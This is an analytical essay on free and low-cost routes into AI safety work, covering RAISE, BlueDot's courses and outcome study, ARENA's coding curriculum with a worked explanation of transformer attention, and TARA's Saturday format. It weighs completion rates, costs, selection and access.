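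Then a large research organisation ended its trial funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down an application. When the founder asked what version of RAISE they would fund, the answer was roughly that they liked the aim but the lessons weren't developing well. One sceptic said more bluntly that nobody on the team seemed to have done alignment research or to have the technical background they were trying to teach, so they taught obvious things instead of useful ones.

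In November 2021 the founder added a note to the post-mortem, saying that a new course from Cambridge, AGI Safety Fundamentals, looked likely to succeed. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The founder had expected the Cambridge organisers to have more money, time or senior staff, but decided that the main difference was that they used existing readings, while RAISE had tried to write its own. The founder was "honestly perplexed" that nobody at RAISE had thought of this.

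The explanation is probably right, because choosing a good paper takes much less work than writing a good lesson, but the two projects also differed in other ways. Richard Ngo, who chose the Cambridge readings, was doing a doctorate on the foundations of the alignment problem, so he had the knowledge that RAISE's critics said it lacked. The Cambridge course opened to the world during the pandemic, when many people were stuck at home looking for something to join. It also held weekly discussions, whereas RAISE put most of its effort into content. With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

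### Do capable people need a course?

As RAISE was failing, an insider told its founder that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. The insider said the field already had plenty of low-quality research, and that making research-level understanding easier to reach would not help. Other critics went further and argued that anyone capable of an important contribution would find their own way in. On this view, the best work comes from asking questions nobody has thought to ask, which is hard to teach.

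The organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals heard a similar objection when they started. Many established researchers had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and some suspected that anyone serious could do the same. This may even have been a useful test, since a person who works through that much unsorted material is probably determined.

This test is flawed because people in the field see only those who passed it. In Cambridge, people kept coming to a reading group on technical papers, finding they couldn't follow it, and not returning, while experienced members had to keep explaining the same basic ideas. Some of the people who left may have been very able. Teaching yourself also takes a lot of time, and the most able people often have the least of it. Someone working alone can easily spend months on minor posts and miss an important one.

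The test is even worse for widening who contributes to alignment research. Besides ability, it rewards free time, fluent English, and already knowing which websites to read. A capable nurse or physics teacher could fail it for reasons unrelated to how good their research would have been.

The claim about new questions is most plausible for theoretical alignment research. Most of the field runs experiments, and a competent person can do useful experiments without founding a new school of thought. The insider's point about quality is harder to dismiss, because a course that surveys the field makes people better informed, but they may still be poor researchers.

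Critics also worried that a course about AGI would inspire some people to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, but this is weak evidence because anyone applying to a safety course would say so. They argued more convincingly that everyone had heard of AGI once ChatGPT came out, so one more course would add little to the attention it was getting.

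### Readings, a group and somebody to lead it

Ngo and the organisers first tried the curriculum on ten leaders of local AI safety groups in early 2021, then opened it to everyone that summer. One organiser had expected about 50 applications. About 260 people applied, and 168 got places.

Each week for seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading and then met online for an hour and a half in groups of about five. The organisers ranked people by career stage and knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, then grouped similar people together. Participants could then spend another four weeks on a project of their own.

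A facilitator led each discussion. Facilitators were much easier to find than research mentors. By the organisers' rough classification, only 4 of the 28 had a doctorate in machine learning or worked in it professionally. Even so, there were soon too few of them. In 2022 the organisers were sending last-minute messages to acquaintances to ask if anyone could lead a group, and in early 2024 the number of facilitators still limited the number of places. Unlike Code in Place, the course had no large supply of qualified volunteers. BlueDot responded by paying "teaching fellows", who each lead five to ten groups and must run a mock discussion before they are hired.

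About 120 of the 168 people admitted in 2021, or 71 per cent, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. One of the organisers later put completion across BlueDot's courses at about 75 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary online courses. The comparison is fairer than it looks, because Reich found a rate of about 20 per cent among people who planned to earn a certificate, and people who apply to a course presumably plan to finish it. But attending discussions is easier than passing marked work, and the organisers had already turned away a third of the applicants, so 46 per cent of everyone who applied attended regularly.

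The failure of the course's exercises is the best clue to what the groups added. The 2021 curriculum included exercises to do during or after the reading. Most participants who gave feedback hadn't found them useful or hadn't done them, because the facilitators never asked about them. The same people did the readings, which they knew they would have to discuss. This is only an anecdote, and perhaps the exercises were just dull, but it fits many participants' reports that they read the material because other people expected them to.

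Groups also caused problems. A few dwindled to nothing while others thrived. Some participants held back in discussion because they felt less knowledgeable than the others or faced a language barrier.

### BlueDot at the end of 2026

The team behind the course founded BlueDot in 2022 to work on courses full time. According to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, they believed that many people had the skills to work on important problems and wanted more support before changing careers.

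As of late November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *About us* listed a staff of 20, with plans to reach 50 within a year, and $71 million raised since it started. BlueDot now runs courses in AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, so many of its 10,000 participants did not study alignment. The closest descendant of the Cambridge course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes two to three hours of reading and writing before each two-hour video meeting of about eight people with an expert facilitator.

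The project is now a separate course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which takes 25 hours. In weekly check-ins, an expert helps participants scope and correct their projects. Applicants should already be able to code. A beginner who follows BlueDot's advice and takes the strategy course first would need about 80 hours for the three courses and would have to apply to each one.

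The sprint does produce small-scale research. In January 2026 one participant, Ivan Wiryadi, translated test conversations into Indonesian to see whether existing language-model probes could still detect which ones were high-stakes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for one model fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, according to BlueDot Impact's summary of the project. The project was narrow enough to finish in a few weeks, and most alignment researchers would have needed a translator to do it.

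#### Free to read, hard to join

Anyone can read BlueDot Impact's course materials, but admission to its courses is selective. In April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of the applicants to its strategy course and about three quarters of the applicants to its governance course, though it thought most of those rejected from the governance course had picked the wrong course. Li-Lian Ang, a BlueDot staff member, explained why people should apply when the materials are free. She pointed to BlueDot's community, grants and individual advice, and hardly mentioned the teaching.

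Ang also said that BlueDot wants people who are already applying for jobs, going to events, building things or talking to people in the field. BlueDot says it has turned down people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest job titles who showed more drive. This preference should help outsiders without famous employers, but it does less for someone who has two jobs or lives where there are no events to go to.

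BlueDot Impact's stated goal is to grow the field. It estimated that the field had about 2,000 full-time workers and wrote that 100,000 would be needed by 2030. Nobody could recruit that many people from the usual sources, so success would almost have to widen the field in some respects, but the target doesn't specify which.

#### Money for time and computers

People taking a free course still have to cover their living costs. BlueDot has started to address this and has awarded $12.6 million in grants. Its career transition grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, let people leave their jobs and move into the field. Its "rapid grants" are much smaller. The first 77 totaled just over $50,000, an average of about $650, and most paid for computing.

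Two of the larger rapid grants went to places outside the field's main centres. AI Safety Poland received $4,800 for meetups around the country, and dozens of people it referred have taken a BlueDot course. A group in Buenos Aires received $4,200 to pay facilitators for a local project sprint. These grants are far less than the cost of one programme in California that covers flights and hotels, and a group that lasts could keep finding people for years. BlueDot doesn't report how many people from either country have gone on to do research.

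Its newer programmes mostly bring people to California. In BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, 24 people spent four days in Berkeley reading, debating and writing career plans. The Deep Field Fellowship, due to start in February 2027, will last eight weeks in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* promises to cover flights, housing and food, which removes one barrier for people from poorer countries. They would still need to have eight weeks free and get permission to enter the United States.

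#### What happens to people who study alone

BlueDot could run a good test of self-study, since people can use the same readings with or without a group. It also offers a two-hour introduction designed for one person, and has offered a self-paced version of its governance course. It does not appear to have published completion figures for any of these, so nobody can say how much of the 75 per cent is due to the groups.

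The open curriculum has two uses that are easier to see. It advertises the course, and several participants in 2024 said they had looked through all of it before deciding to apply. Organisers elsewhere can also borrow it. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum on five Monday evenings between 23 November and 21 December 2026, with 10 to 12 people in a room and sessions in English or French. The student group MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers many of the same topics in eight weekly meetings, with no work outside them. A French speaker in Montréal who joins such a group benefits from the free material without studying alone, and BlueDot's totals probably don't include them.

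### What became of the class of 2022

BlueDot has made one serious attempt to find out what its participants did next. In 2022 it received 450 applications for the alignment course and offered 342 places, at a cost of about £440 per student. Two years later its staff looked up all 342 people on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent a survey.

BlueDot Impact estimates that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when it accepted them and that 123 (36 per cent, which BlueDot gives as 37) were doing so roughly full time by early 2024. That is an increase of 105 people, 85 of whom had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan.

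Multiplying £440 by 342 students gives a total cost of about £150,000. What that money bought depends on how many of the 105 needed the course:

| Who counts as a result of the course | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered AI safety | 105 | about £1,400 |
| Those with no earlier plan to | 20 | about £7,500 |
| Just over half of those 20 | 11 | about £13,700 |

The table includes the last row because BlueDot's account is inconsistent. In its analysis, BlueDot says that "most of" the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, but in its conclusion it counts all 20. Even £13,700 is well below a researcher's annual salary, so the course could be good value on any row. But the rows differ greatly in how strongly they support the claim that a free course changes who enters the field.

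BlueDot thinks it also helped the other 85 by getting them into useful jobs sooner, which is plausible. One participant in the 2021 round expected that they would have read most of the material anyway, but months or years later. If the course brought each of the 85 forward by six months, it added about 42 years of work, at a cost of roughly £3,500 per year. The six months is a guess, and the study has no data from which to measure the real figure.

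#### The people BlueDot didn't follow

The study has no comparison group. AI safety was growing fast between 2022 and 2024, and people who had applied to an alignment course were the most likely to join the field, so some would have entered it without the course. BlueDot could have used the same method to look up the 108 applicants it did not accept. They were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but it would have put some limit on how large that effect could be. Choosing randomly among borderline applicants would have given a better comparison.

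BlueDot's later work offers a little evidence about that missing group. Adam Jones, then on its staff, looked up a few people whom BlueDot had rejected for the March 2024 course and found that some were already seriously trying to get into AI safety or had succeeded. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) took this as a sign that the course had turned away good applicants, but it is equally a sign that good applicants can manage without the course.

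The size of the result is another reason for caution. Alumni of one course in one year would equal almost a third of the roughly 400 people Hilton estimated were in the field in January 2023. BlueDot was probably using a broader definition, since its staff looked for any "AI safety-motivated work". Nearly everyone entering the field around then may also have taken this course, because everyone already in the field told them to. In that case, BlueDot would have a long list of successful alumni whether or not the course had any effect.

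BlueDot also acknowledges that in 2022 it did not know who was doing the readings or attending each session. Someone who was accepted but never attended would still count among the 342, and among the 123 if they later found a job in AI safety.

Some problems with the study may make the course look less effective than it was. Applicants had reason to exaggerate their interest in an AI safety career, so some of the 85 may have been far less committed than they sounded, and the course may have persuaded more than 20. At least one participant in the 2021 round used the course to decide that a career in AI safety was not for them. That saved them years of doubt, but it would count as a failure if success were measured by job changes.

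More recently, BlueDot Impact has advertised on its front page that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define its terms or explain how it counted, so the figure is of little use. If all 10,000 people it has trained were graduates, 25 per cent would be 2,500, which is about the size of the whole field as estimated by BlueDot's own head. Elsewhere on its website, BlueDot says that hundreds of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Both statements can be true if graduates are a small part of those trained, if many of the roles are in biosecurity, or if people soon leave them.

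### Getting people to finish a project

Reading about research and doing some are far apart, so the share of participants who submit a project may be more informative than attendance. It rose sharply over three runs of the alignment course:

| | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submissions that judges rated high-quality | – | 42% | 56% |
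| Participants with a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |
| Participants who attended session 8 | – | 71% | 67% |

A high-quality project has to be new, clearly written and likely to be useful to others. If more than a quarter of participants really produced one in about 20 hours, that is a striking result for a free course.

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) lists what BlueDot changed before the June run. Participants stayed with the same group for the project instead of moving to a new one. They got templates for the proposal and write-up, and examples of good earlier projects. At each weekly meeting they reported on their last goal and set a new one. They also had to give each other feedback.

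Many participants said this accountability was the main benefit of the project meetings. The large trials of planning prompts described earlier found that writing a plan did not raise completion. A BlueDot participant also writes a plan, but then has to tell the same seven or eight people a week later whether it worked, which may matter a lot. The formal deadline can't have helped much, because several people complained that they had trouble finding out when it was.

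Jones is unsure which of the changes helped, and they may not explain the whole rise. BlueDot advertised the June course differently and had revised its application form, so it may have admitted different people. After the March run, Jones planned to prioritise doctoral students, 27 per cent of whom had produced high-quality projects, the highest rate of any group. BlueDot also hired judges through a formal process for the first time in June, and the new judges may have been more generous.

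Jones also intended to be stricter about removing people who missed many sessions. Suppose 36 of 100 participants submit a project, and BlueDot removes 20 absentees who would not have submitted one. The completion rate rises from 36 to 45 per cent (36 out of 80) with no additional projects. It isn't clear whether BlueDot left such people out of its June figure, but if it did, that alone could account for a good part of the gain.

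BlueDot could distinguish between these explanations by giving every group the same templates and randomly assigning the weekly goals to half of the groups. It now runs enough groups to do this. The trial would cost little and would be useful to organisers of similar courses.

By the end, participants mostly lacked help from someone who knew more than they did. They ran into coding problems that nobody in the group could solve, and their peers often worked on other topics and couldn't judge their projects. Jones thought participants learned the content of the field very well, but that most had only gone from "poor" to "okay" on research taste, the ability to tell a good research idea from a bad one. That is about what one would expect from 20 hours, and roughly what the insider who talked to RAISE's founder had warned of. BlueDot has responded by adding an expert to the project sprint and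 steering its graduates towards fellowships with research mentors.

### Who takes the course

BlueDot keeps extensive records, but very little is public about who its participants are. The only public figures on gender come from a feedback survey in the summer of 2021, which just 83 people answered. Of these, 82 per cent were men and 18 per cent were women. Seventy per cent were white and 1 per cent, or one person, was black. The median age was 24. The organisers noted that the gender ratio was about the same as among American computer science graduates and worse than in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long promoted AI safety. Many participants came from that movement. One participant said the guest talks had made it clear how few women worked in the field.

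The organisers added optional demographic questions to the next application form, so BlueDot must have several years of answers by now. It could easily publish a table like the one MATS has produced for its own applicants.

The only data on education is a breakdown by career stage from March 2024. Working professionals attended the most sessions, 7.6 on average, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for a few carefully chosen school pupils. Jones suggests that people with jobs have steadier timetables and that those who sign up may be more serious. This is mildly encouraging for widening participation by profession, because a full-time job need not stop someone from taking part.

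#### Rich countries and poor ones

The evidence on countries is less encouraging. Jones counted participants as "strong" if their application received the top score, they submitted a high-quality project or a facilitator singled them out. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94 per cent came from countries with an average income above $20,000 per person, compared with 81 per cent of the others.

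That gap means that if a quarter of all participants were strong, about 28 per cent of those from richer countries would be, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those from poorer ones. Part of the gap may reflect how BlueDot identified strong participants, since its own first impression of an application could qualify someone as "strong", and the project judges gave marks for clear writing in English. Jones offers other explanations, including better schooling, more money and free time, and faster internet in richer countries. BlueDot had offered small grants for projects and for better microphones, but these evidently did not close the gap.

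Jones decided against using country in admissions, partly because it seemed unfair. In the same review, he planned to favour doctoral students and to use writing quality to decide borderline cases. Both criteria are defensible because they relate to the work, but they may also bring back some of the filtering by country that he had ruled out.

In March 2024, BlueDot mostly couldn't tell in advance who would do well, which weakens the case for filtering hard. Of those with the top application score, 14 per cent produced a high-quality project, compared with 12 per cent of other participants. Top scorers were no more likely to attend regularly, though facilitators did single them out more often (11 per cent, compared with 5). As at MATS, figures for admitted people alone probably understate how well the application predicts performance. But if a course can't tell its best applicants from its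 borderline ones, it has little to lose by admitting more people with unfamiliar backgrounds.

#### Friends of friends

Sixty per cent of those accepted in March 2024 had heard of the course through a recommendation. Twenty per cent came through effective altruism and another 15 per cent through 80,000 Hours. Applicants from LessWrong did best. BlueDot accepted 63 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of those accepted produced a high-quality project. Jones thinks this is partly because they are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. He also suspects that they share BlueDot's view of the problem, which makes acceptance more likely.

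Recruiting like this is cheap and works well, but it mostly reaches people who are already near the field. BlueDot has tried to reach others through paid advertising. In March 2024 it accepted only 14 per cent of the applicants who came through LinkedIn advertisements. A third of those accepted dropped out, about twice the usual rate, and none was a strong participant, though the numbers were very small. In June it spent about £228 on LinkedIn per accepted applicant, half what it had cost to teach a student in 2022. On Reddit it paid £1,575 per application and accepted nobody.

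The most promising outside source of applicants was Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes cartoons about science and the future. BlueDot accepted 15 per cent of the applicants who came from the channel. Of those accepted, 45 per cent missed at most one session, the best record of any source, and only 9 per cent dropped out. A popular video evidently attracts many people who aren't ready for the course, and a few who have no friends in the field but are more dependable than those who do.

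## The ARENA coding curriculum, studied alone, full-time and on Saturdays

BlueDot's alignment course is mostly reading and discussion, and its participants tended to get stuck when their projects needed code. The best-known free material for learning to code for alignment research comes from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches a full-time course in London about three times a year and puts the exercises online. Other organisations use them in part-time courses, so people can do the same exercises alone, full-time in London, or with a local group on Saturdays.

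The curriculum covers the basics of neural networks, then interpretability, then reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its actions), and then the design of tests for language models. Most exercises rebuild something that already exists. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, writers start a set of exercises from existing code, so ARENA did not have to invent its content, which RAISE tried to do.

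### Building a small transformer

On one of the most important days, learners write their own version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in text and produces a probability for every word that could come next.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second list that encodes the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be hard to tell apart.

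The hardest piece to write is attention, the step that mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The program computes three lists from each token's numbers, called the query, the key and the value. For the token "chased" in "The dog chased", it multiplies the query of "chased" by the key of each token, number by number, then adds up the products and divides by a constant. Suppose the scores are 0 for "The", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "chased". The program raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by the total, 11.11. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The update for "chased" is the average of the three tokens' values with these weights, so two thirds of it comes from "dog".

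GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each layer runs twelve copies of this calculation with different queries, keys and values. After attention, each layer processes every token separately. At the end, the program turns the last token's numbers into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens.

During training, the network predicts the next token at every position at once, so the attention step has to stop each token from drawing on later ones. The program does this by replacing the later tokens' scores with a huge negative number, which makes their weights zero. If a learner forgets to do this, the network can copy the answer from the next position. Its training error then drops almost to nothing, but the text it generates is gibberish.

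ARENA's exercises come with tests, so a learner can find a mistake like this in seconds, whereas a researcher has no such test. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS who has taken and taught the course, adds that the exercises are small and self-contained, so learners get little practice at deciding what to try.

### What a lone learner needs

The most detailed advice for people working alone is in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (Lang, 2025), although Lang took the course in person and did not try it alone. As a short trial, he suggests doing enough of the prerequisites to get by, which takes more than a day, and then two days of the course. The first, on image-recognition networks, teaches how to assemble a network from smaller parts, and the second covers transformers. Anyone who gets through the trial can probably manage the rest and will know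 roughly how long it would take.

A complete beginner would not meet the requirements for *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, AI Safety Montréal's new Saturday course based on the ARENA exercises. Students need Python, a good working knowledge of English, and solid foundations in linear algebra, calculus and probability (or current courses in them). They don't need a degree, and familiarity with PyTorch, the software library they use to build neural networks, is helpful but not essential.

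Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The basic GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, which take up roughly half a gigabyte. Lang writes that one graphics processor is enough if learners skip the section on training across several. According to ARENA in 12 Weeks' *How the course works*, the official notebooks run in Google Colab, which lets people use Google's computers through a web browser. Some exercises on testing models send requests to commercial models, which can cost money.

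The main difficulty is the time it takes. People on the London course spend six to seven hours a day programming in pairs, and Lang counts nine days' worth of material in the interpretability week. He expects people studying alone to get stuck more often and for longer, because they have no partner or teaching assistant to ask. Two people who take turns also tire less quickly. He therefore advises people studying alone to skip whatever interests them less.

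Lang also noticed that ARENA, despite having "alignment" in its name, taught almost nothing about how to align an AI system. This is less true now, because ARENA has added a chapter on alignment science and exercises on AI control, the practice of limiting the harm a model could do if it had bad goals.

### Who finishes alone

There appear to be no public figures on how many people start the exercises alone, how many finish, or what they do afterwards. In a comment on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a member of ARENA's staff wrote that people "generally struggle to work through ARENA materials themselves". This impression deserves some weight because staff hear from many learners, but the comment gives no numbers to support it.

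It is possible to finish the ARENA curriculum alone. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rated the experience 9 out of 10 and complained only that the order of the sections was sometimes confusing and that studying alone "can get isolating". Zhang is a software engineer who encountered machine learning during a master's degree in computer science and had already started learning interpretability with an AI tutor. People who give up early rarely write about it, so accounts like this are weak evidence of how the average learner fares.

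*deco's Quick takes* describes a harder experience. deco, an app developer who had lost a job and had savings to live on, took ARBOx, an Oxford course that compresses ARENA into two weeks, and then worked on the full exercises alone. After four weeks alone, deco was still on the fundamentals, which the London course covers in one week. The main obstacles were PyTorch, linear algebra and operations on large grids of numbers. deco had chosen to go slowly and learn the basics properly, which seems sensible, but few people can spend a month on the first quarter of a curriculum.

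AI tutors may have made this easier. A current model can explain an error message at any hour, which covers part of a teaching assistant's job. But it can also write the whole attention step on request, and experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that people who mainly ask for answers learn less.

Learners can also study together without a teacher. ARENA in 12 Weeks adapts the exercises for groups of two or three people who can write Python but haven't studied machine learning. They read an explanation during the week, then meet for three to four hours to work through the notebook on one shared screen. This costs almost nothing and could work in any city with two interested people, but no results seem to be available.

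Someone who finishes the curriculum alone also has to convince others that they did. SPAR, a programme that pairs people with research mentors, tells technical applicants that completing the ARENA curriculum can strengthen an application. A place on the London course is easy to verify and shows that the applicant passed a coding test and an interview. Someone who studied at home can offer only their word and any code they have posted.

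### Five weeks in London

The eighth round of the London course, ARENA 8.0, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, set a coding test and held interviews. Its report gives the number of successful applicants as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The figure of 35 fits the report's other numbers, since eight of those selected could not come and 27 started. One person left and 26 finished.

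A typical day starts with a lecture, and then participants work through the exercises in pairs. They can message a teaching assistant for help. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form, and ARENA uses the answers to match people who work well together. Participants praised the teaching assistants most, while opinions on pair programming varied more widely. ARENA also arranges housing and invites speakers from AI companies and research groups. In the last week, participants do their own project and get careers advice.

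The 96 per cent completion rate is the share of participants who stayed to the end, not the share who completed the exercises. Some got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

All 26 finishers had a degree or were studying for one. Twelve held or were pursuing a doctorate, and eight already had experience in AI safety. Seven were women. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme, and it advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety. The round brought in people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, so it widened the range of disciplines in the field, but hardly the range of education levels.

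ARENA's account of the previous round also has some figures for the one before it:

| Round | Applications | Finishers | Women | Held or pursuing a doctorate | Guessed time to learn the content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | about 280 | 27 | 6 (22%) | – | – |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 | 10 (34%) | 7 | 9.4 weeks |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 7 (27%) | 12 | 9.6 weeks |

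Applications doubled over three rounds while the number of places barely changed, so the course became more selective. People with strong credentials are the easiest to select, which may explain the rise from seven to twelve doctorates, but the groups are small enough that it may be chance. The share of women shows no trend. ARENA has since invited applications for a ninth and a tenth round.

#### What the participants gained

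Participants rated their own skills out of ten before and after the course. In ARENA 8.0, the average rating rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 for interpretability and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. Confidence in building a simple transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, so many could probably have made a fair attempt at it before they arrived. Nobody tested their skills independently at the end, and people who have just enjoyed five weeks of teaching may overrate their skills.

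ARENA also asked how long it would have taken to learn each week's content equally well alone. The average answers were 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for testing models. They add up to 9.6 weeks for material taught in four. The estimate excludes the fifth week, which was for the project.

The total is close to the previous round's, but the estimate for the fundamentals rose from 1.6 to 2.6 weeks, and the estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 to 2.4 weeks, although ARENA had added interpretability material. These are rough guesses by different groups of people.

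ARENA's question also assumes that participants would have finished the material on their own. One participant wrote that the course had not taught the material much faster than self-study would have, but had provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If that is typical, the weeks saved matter less than the number of people who would never have done the exercises without the course, which ARENA's question doesn't measure.

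#### Jobs they already had

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so these jobs are not evidence that the course helps people find work. The course may still have made them better at those jobs.

Six others were in the middle of applying for particular jobs, and two of these applications came about because of the course or the office where it took place. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had been hired yet. Eight more were actively applying for jobs, five planned to, and one was heading for a neighbouring field.

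The staff member who commented on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* wrote that they had looked at applicants near the borderline and found that attending had an effect, but ARENA has not published this comparison. People just above and just below the bar should be similar, so it is more informative than comparing participants with everyone ARENA rejected. The same staff member conceded that signalling could explain the result. If fellowships treat ARENA on a CV as a mark of quality, attending would help a person win a place that would otherwise go to someone else, even if they had learned nothing.

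The MATS research manager thinks signalling is the course's main benefit, and points out that at least four people went from ARBOx, a much shorter two-week course, to highly selective programmes. Their success could also mean that two weeks is enough to learn the most useful parts. A member of the ARBOx team replied that its participants gain confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from the exercises alone.

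### Fourteen Saturdays in Australia

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is for people who can't spend five weeks in London. In its funding application, TARA argued that most capable people in Australia and New Zealand couldn't attend ARENA because they would have to go overseas and take a long time off work.

TARA's first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. It admitted 21 of 46 applicants, without interviews. Participants met every Saturday from 9.30 to 5 for a lecture and pair programming, and a teaching assistant helped both groups remotely. They also studied for about three and a half hours during the week. Each Saturday covered roughly one day of the London course. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so TARA left out reinforcement learning and kept the last three weeks for projects.

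Nineteen of the 21 participants (90 per cent) finished, which meant attending at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completing a project.

Each participant also paid a deposit of A$150. Those who finished got back A$165, so the deposit combined a penalty for dropping out with a small reward for finishing. Nobody can tell how much it helped, because everyone paid it. It may have kept people attending, or it may have put off applicants who doubted they would finish, which would raise the completion rate without helping anyone finish. The evidence on other commitment devices is mixed and does not cover refundable deposits.

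A deposit also excludes people who can't spare the money. AI Safety Montréal's Saturday course charges a refundable $300 deposit but waives it for anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. The course started on 21 November 2026 and has no results yet. Waiving the deposit on request seems better for a programme that wants to reach new people, though it weakens the commitment of those who use the waiver.

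TARA had some problems that the London program handles better. It changed the pairs every week, and some participants felt held back by large differences in skill. TARA also concluded that it had given participants too little help with what to do after the course.

#### After the first round

When the course ended, one participant had an offer from a research programme, and three had part-time AI safety roles that TARA attributes directly to their projects. Six months later, according to TARA's announcement of the next round, 29 per cent had won places on competitive fellowships, 29 per cent had moved into AI safety roles, and the projects had produced two published pieces of research.

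*Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports that, after a year, 9 of the 15 graduates TARA tracked (60 per cent) had obtained a fellowship or an AI safety role. The share of all 21 people admitted would be between 43 per cent, if none of the other six had done so, and 71 per cent, if all six had. Before the course, TARA had aimed for more than half to move into AI safety roles within a year. It may have missed that target, since the nine include people with fellowships.

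These are still good results for a cheap part-time course, but TARA, like BlueDot, had no comparison group.

TARA grew quickly in 2026. In *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, its founder reported that about 75 people had been accepted for the first round of the year, in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore, with nine places still open. For the second round, TARA was also considering Taipei, Hong Kong, Auckland and three Indian cities. Completion figures for the 2026 rounds do not seem to be public. The earlier completion rate of 90 per cent may not hold for several times as many people, because it came from 21 participants in two cities, taught by the people who invented the course.

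### Who can attend, and what it costs

| | Alone | London (ARENA 8.0) | Saturdays (TARA, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone with the skills, English and a computer | People free for five weeks who pass a coding test and an interview | People in two cities with most Saturdays free |
| Applied | No application | 571 | 46 |
| Started | Unknown | 27 | 21 |
| Finished | Unknown | 26 (96%) | 19 (90%) |
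| What they covered | Whatever they choose | Four taught weeks and a project | About eleven days of exercises and a project |
| Reported cost per person | Free | Not given | A$899 |

Across the last two rounds of its London course, ARENA selected 69 people from the new applications, but 17 of them, about a quarter, could not attend because of personal circumstances. They had applied knowing that the course was full-time and in London, and many others must never have applied because it was. A software engineer on £52,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave gives up £5,000, and someone with small children or an unsympathetic employer may not be able to go even if they can afford to.

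TARA's Saturday sessions are open to people who would have had to resign from their jobs to go to London, and 45 per cent of participants in its first round were full-time professionals. Attendance is in person, so the format still rules out anyone who works at weekends or lives far from a participating city. TARA also asks for strong programming or machine-learning skills. Within those limits, it has widened access for people with full-time jobs and people outside London. Adding Manila and cities in India could extend it to countries that barely appear in the surveys of AI researchers. TARA's figures don't cover gender or family income.

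The figure of A$899 per person is too low. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* notes that the organisers were volunteers or paid from other grants, and that TARA used free venues. One organiser guesses that the format costs a fifth to a fifteenth as much as in-person fellowships.

Teachers' pay alone is affordable. For the second round of 2026, TARA offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or roughly A$14,600 over 14 weeks. If each teacher looks after about 26 people, as in the first round of that year, the pay comes to about A$560 per participant. Finding enough teachers may be harder, because they need strong machine-learning skills and must have completed most of the exercises themselves.

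### Ninety per cent against 42

TARA asked its 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum independently. The average answer was 41.8 per cent, and TARA concluded that the structured format had "proved essential". Subtracting 42 from 90 and crediting the Saturdays with the difference of 48 percentage points would be a mistake.

The two figures measure different things. The 90 per cent is the share of people who attended at least 10 of 14 Saturdays and did a project, on a course that left out reinforcement learning. The 41.8 per cent is participants' guess at their chance of completing the whole ARENA curriculum, which is about twice as long and so harder to finish in any format. They would probably have given a higher number for only the material TARA selected.

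The guesses also come only from people who finished. The two who dropped out might have put their chances lower. Those who answered had just spent three months in a group they rated 9.4 out of 10, which could have made studying alone seem bleaker than it would have been.

TARA's participants may just as well have been too optimistic, because people are poor judges of whether they will finish a course, as Reich's Harvard survey showed. They had better preparation and a stronger reason to continue than Reich's respondents, but the true figure for self-study could still be well below 42 per cent.

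Nine of the 19 put their chances of succeeding alone at 30 per cent or less. Since the overall average was 41.8 per cent, the other ten must have averaged at least 52 per cent. So about half thought they would almost certainly or probably have failed alone, while the rest, on average, thought they were more likely than not to succeed. A programme that could tell these two groups apart could give its places to the first and direct the second to the exercises for self-study.

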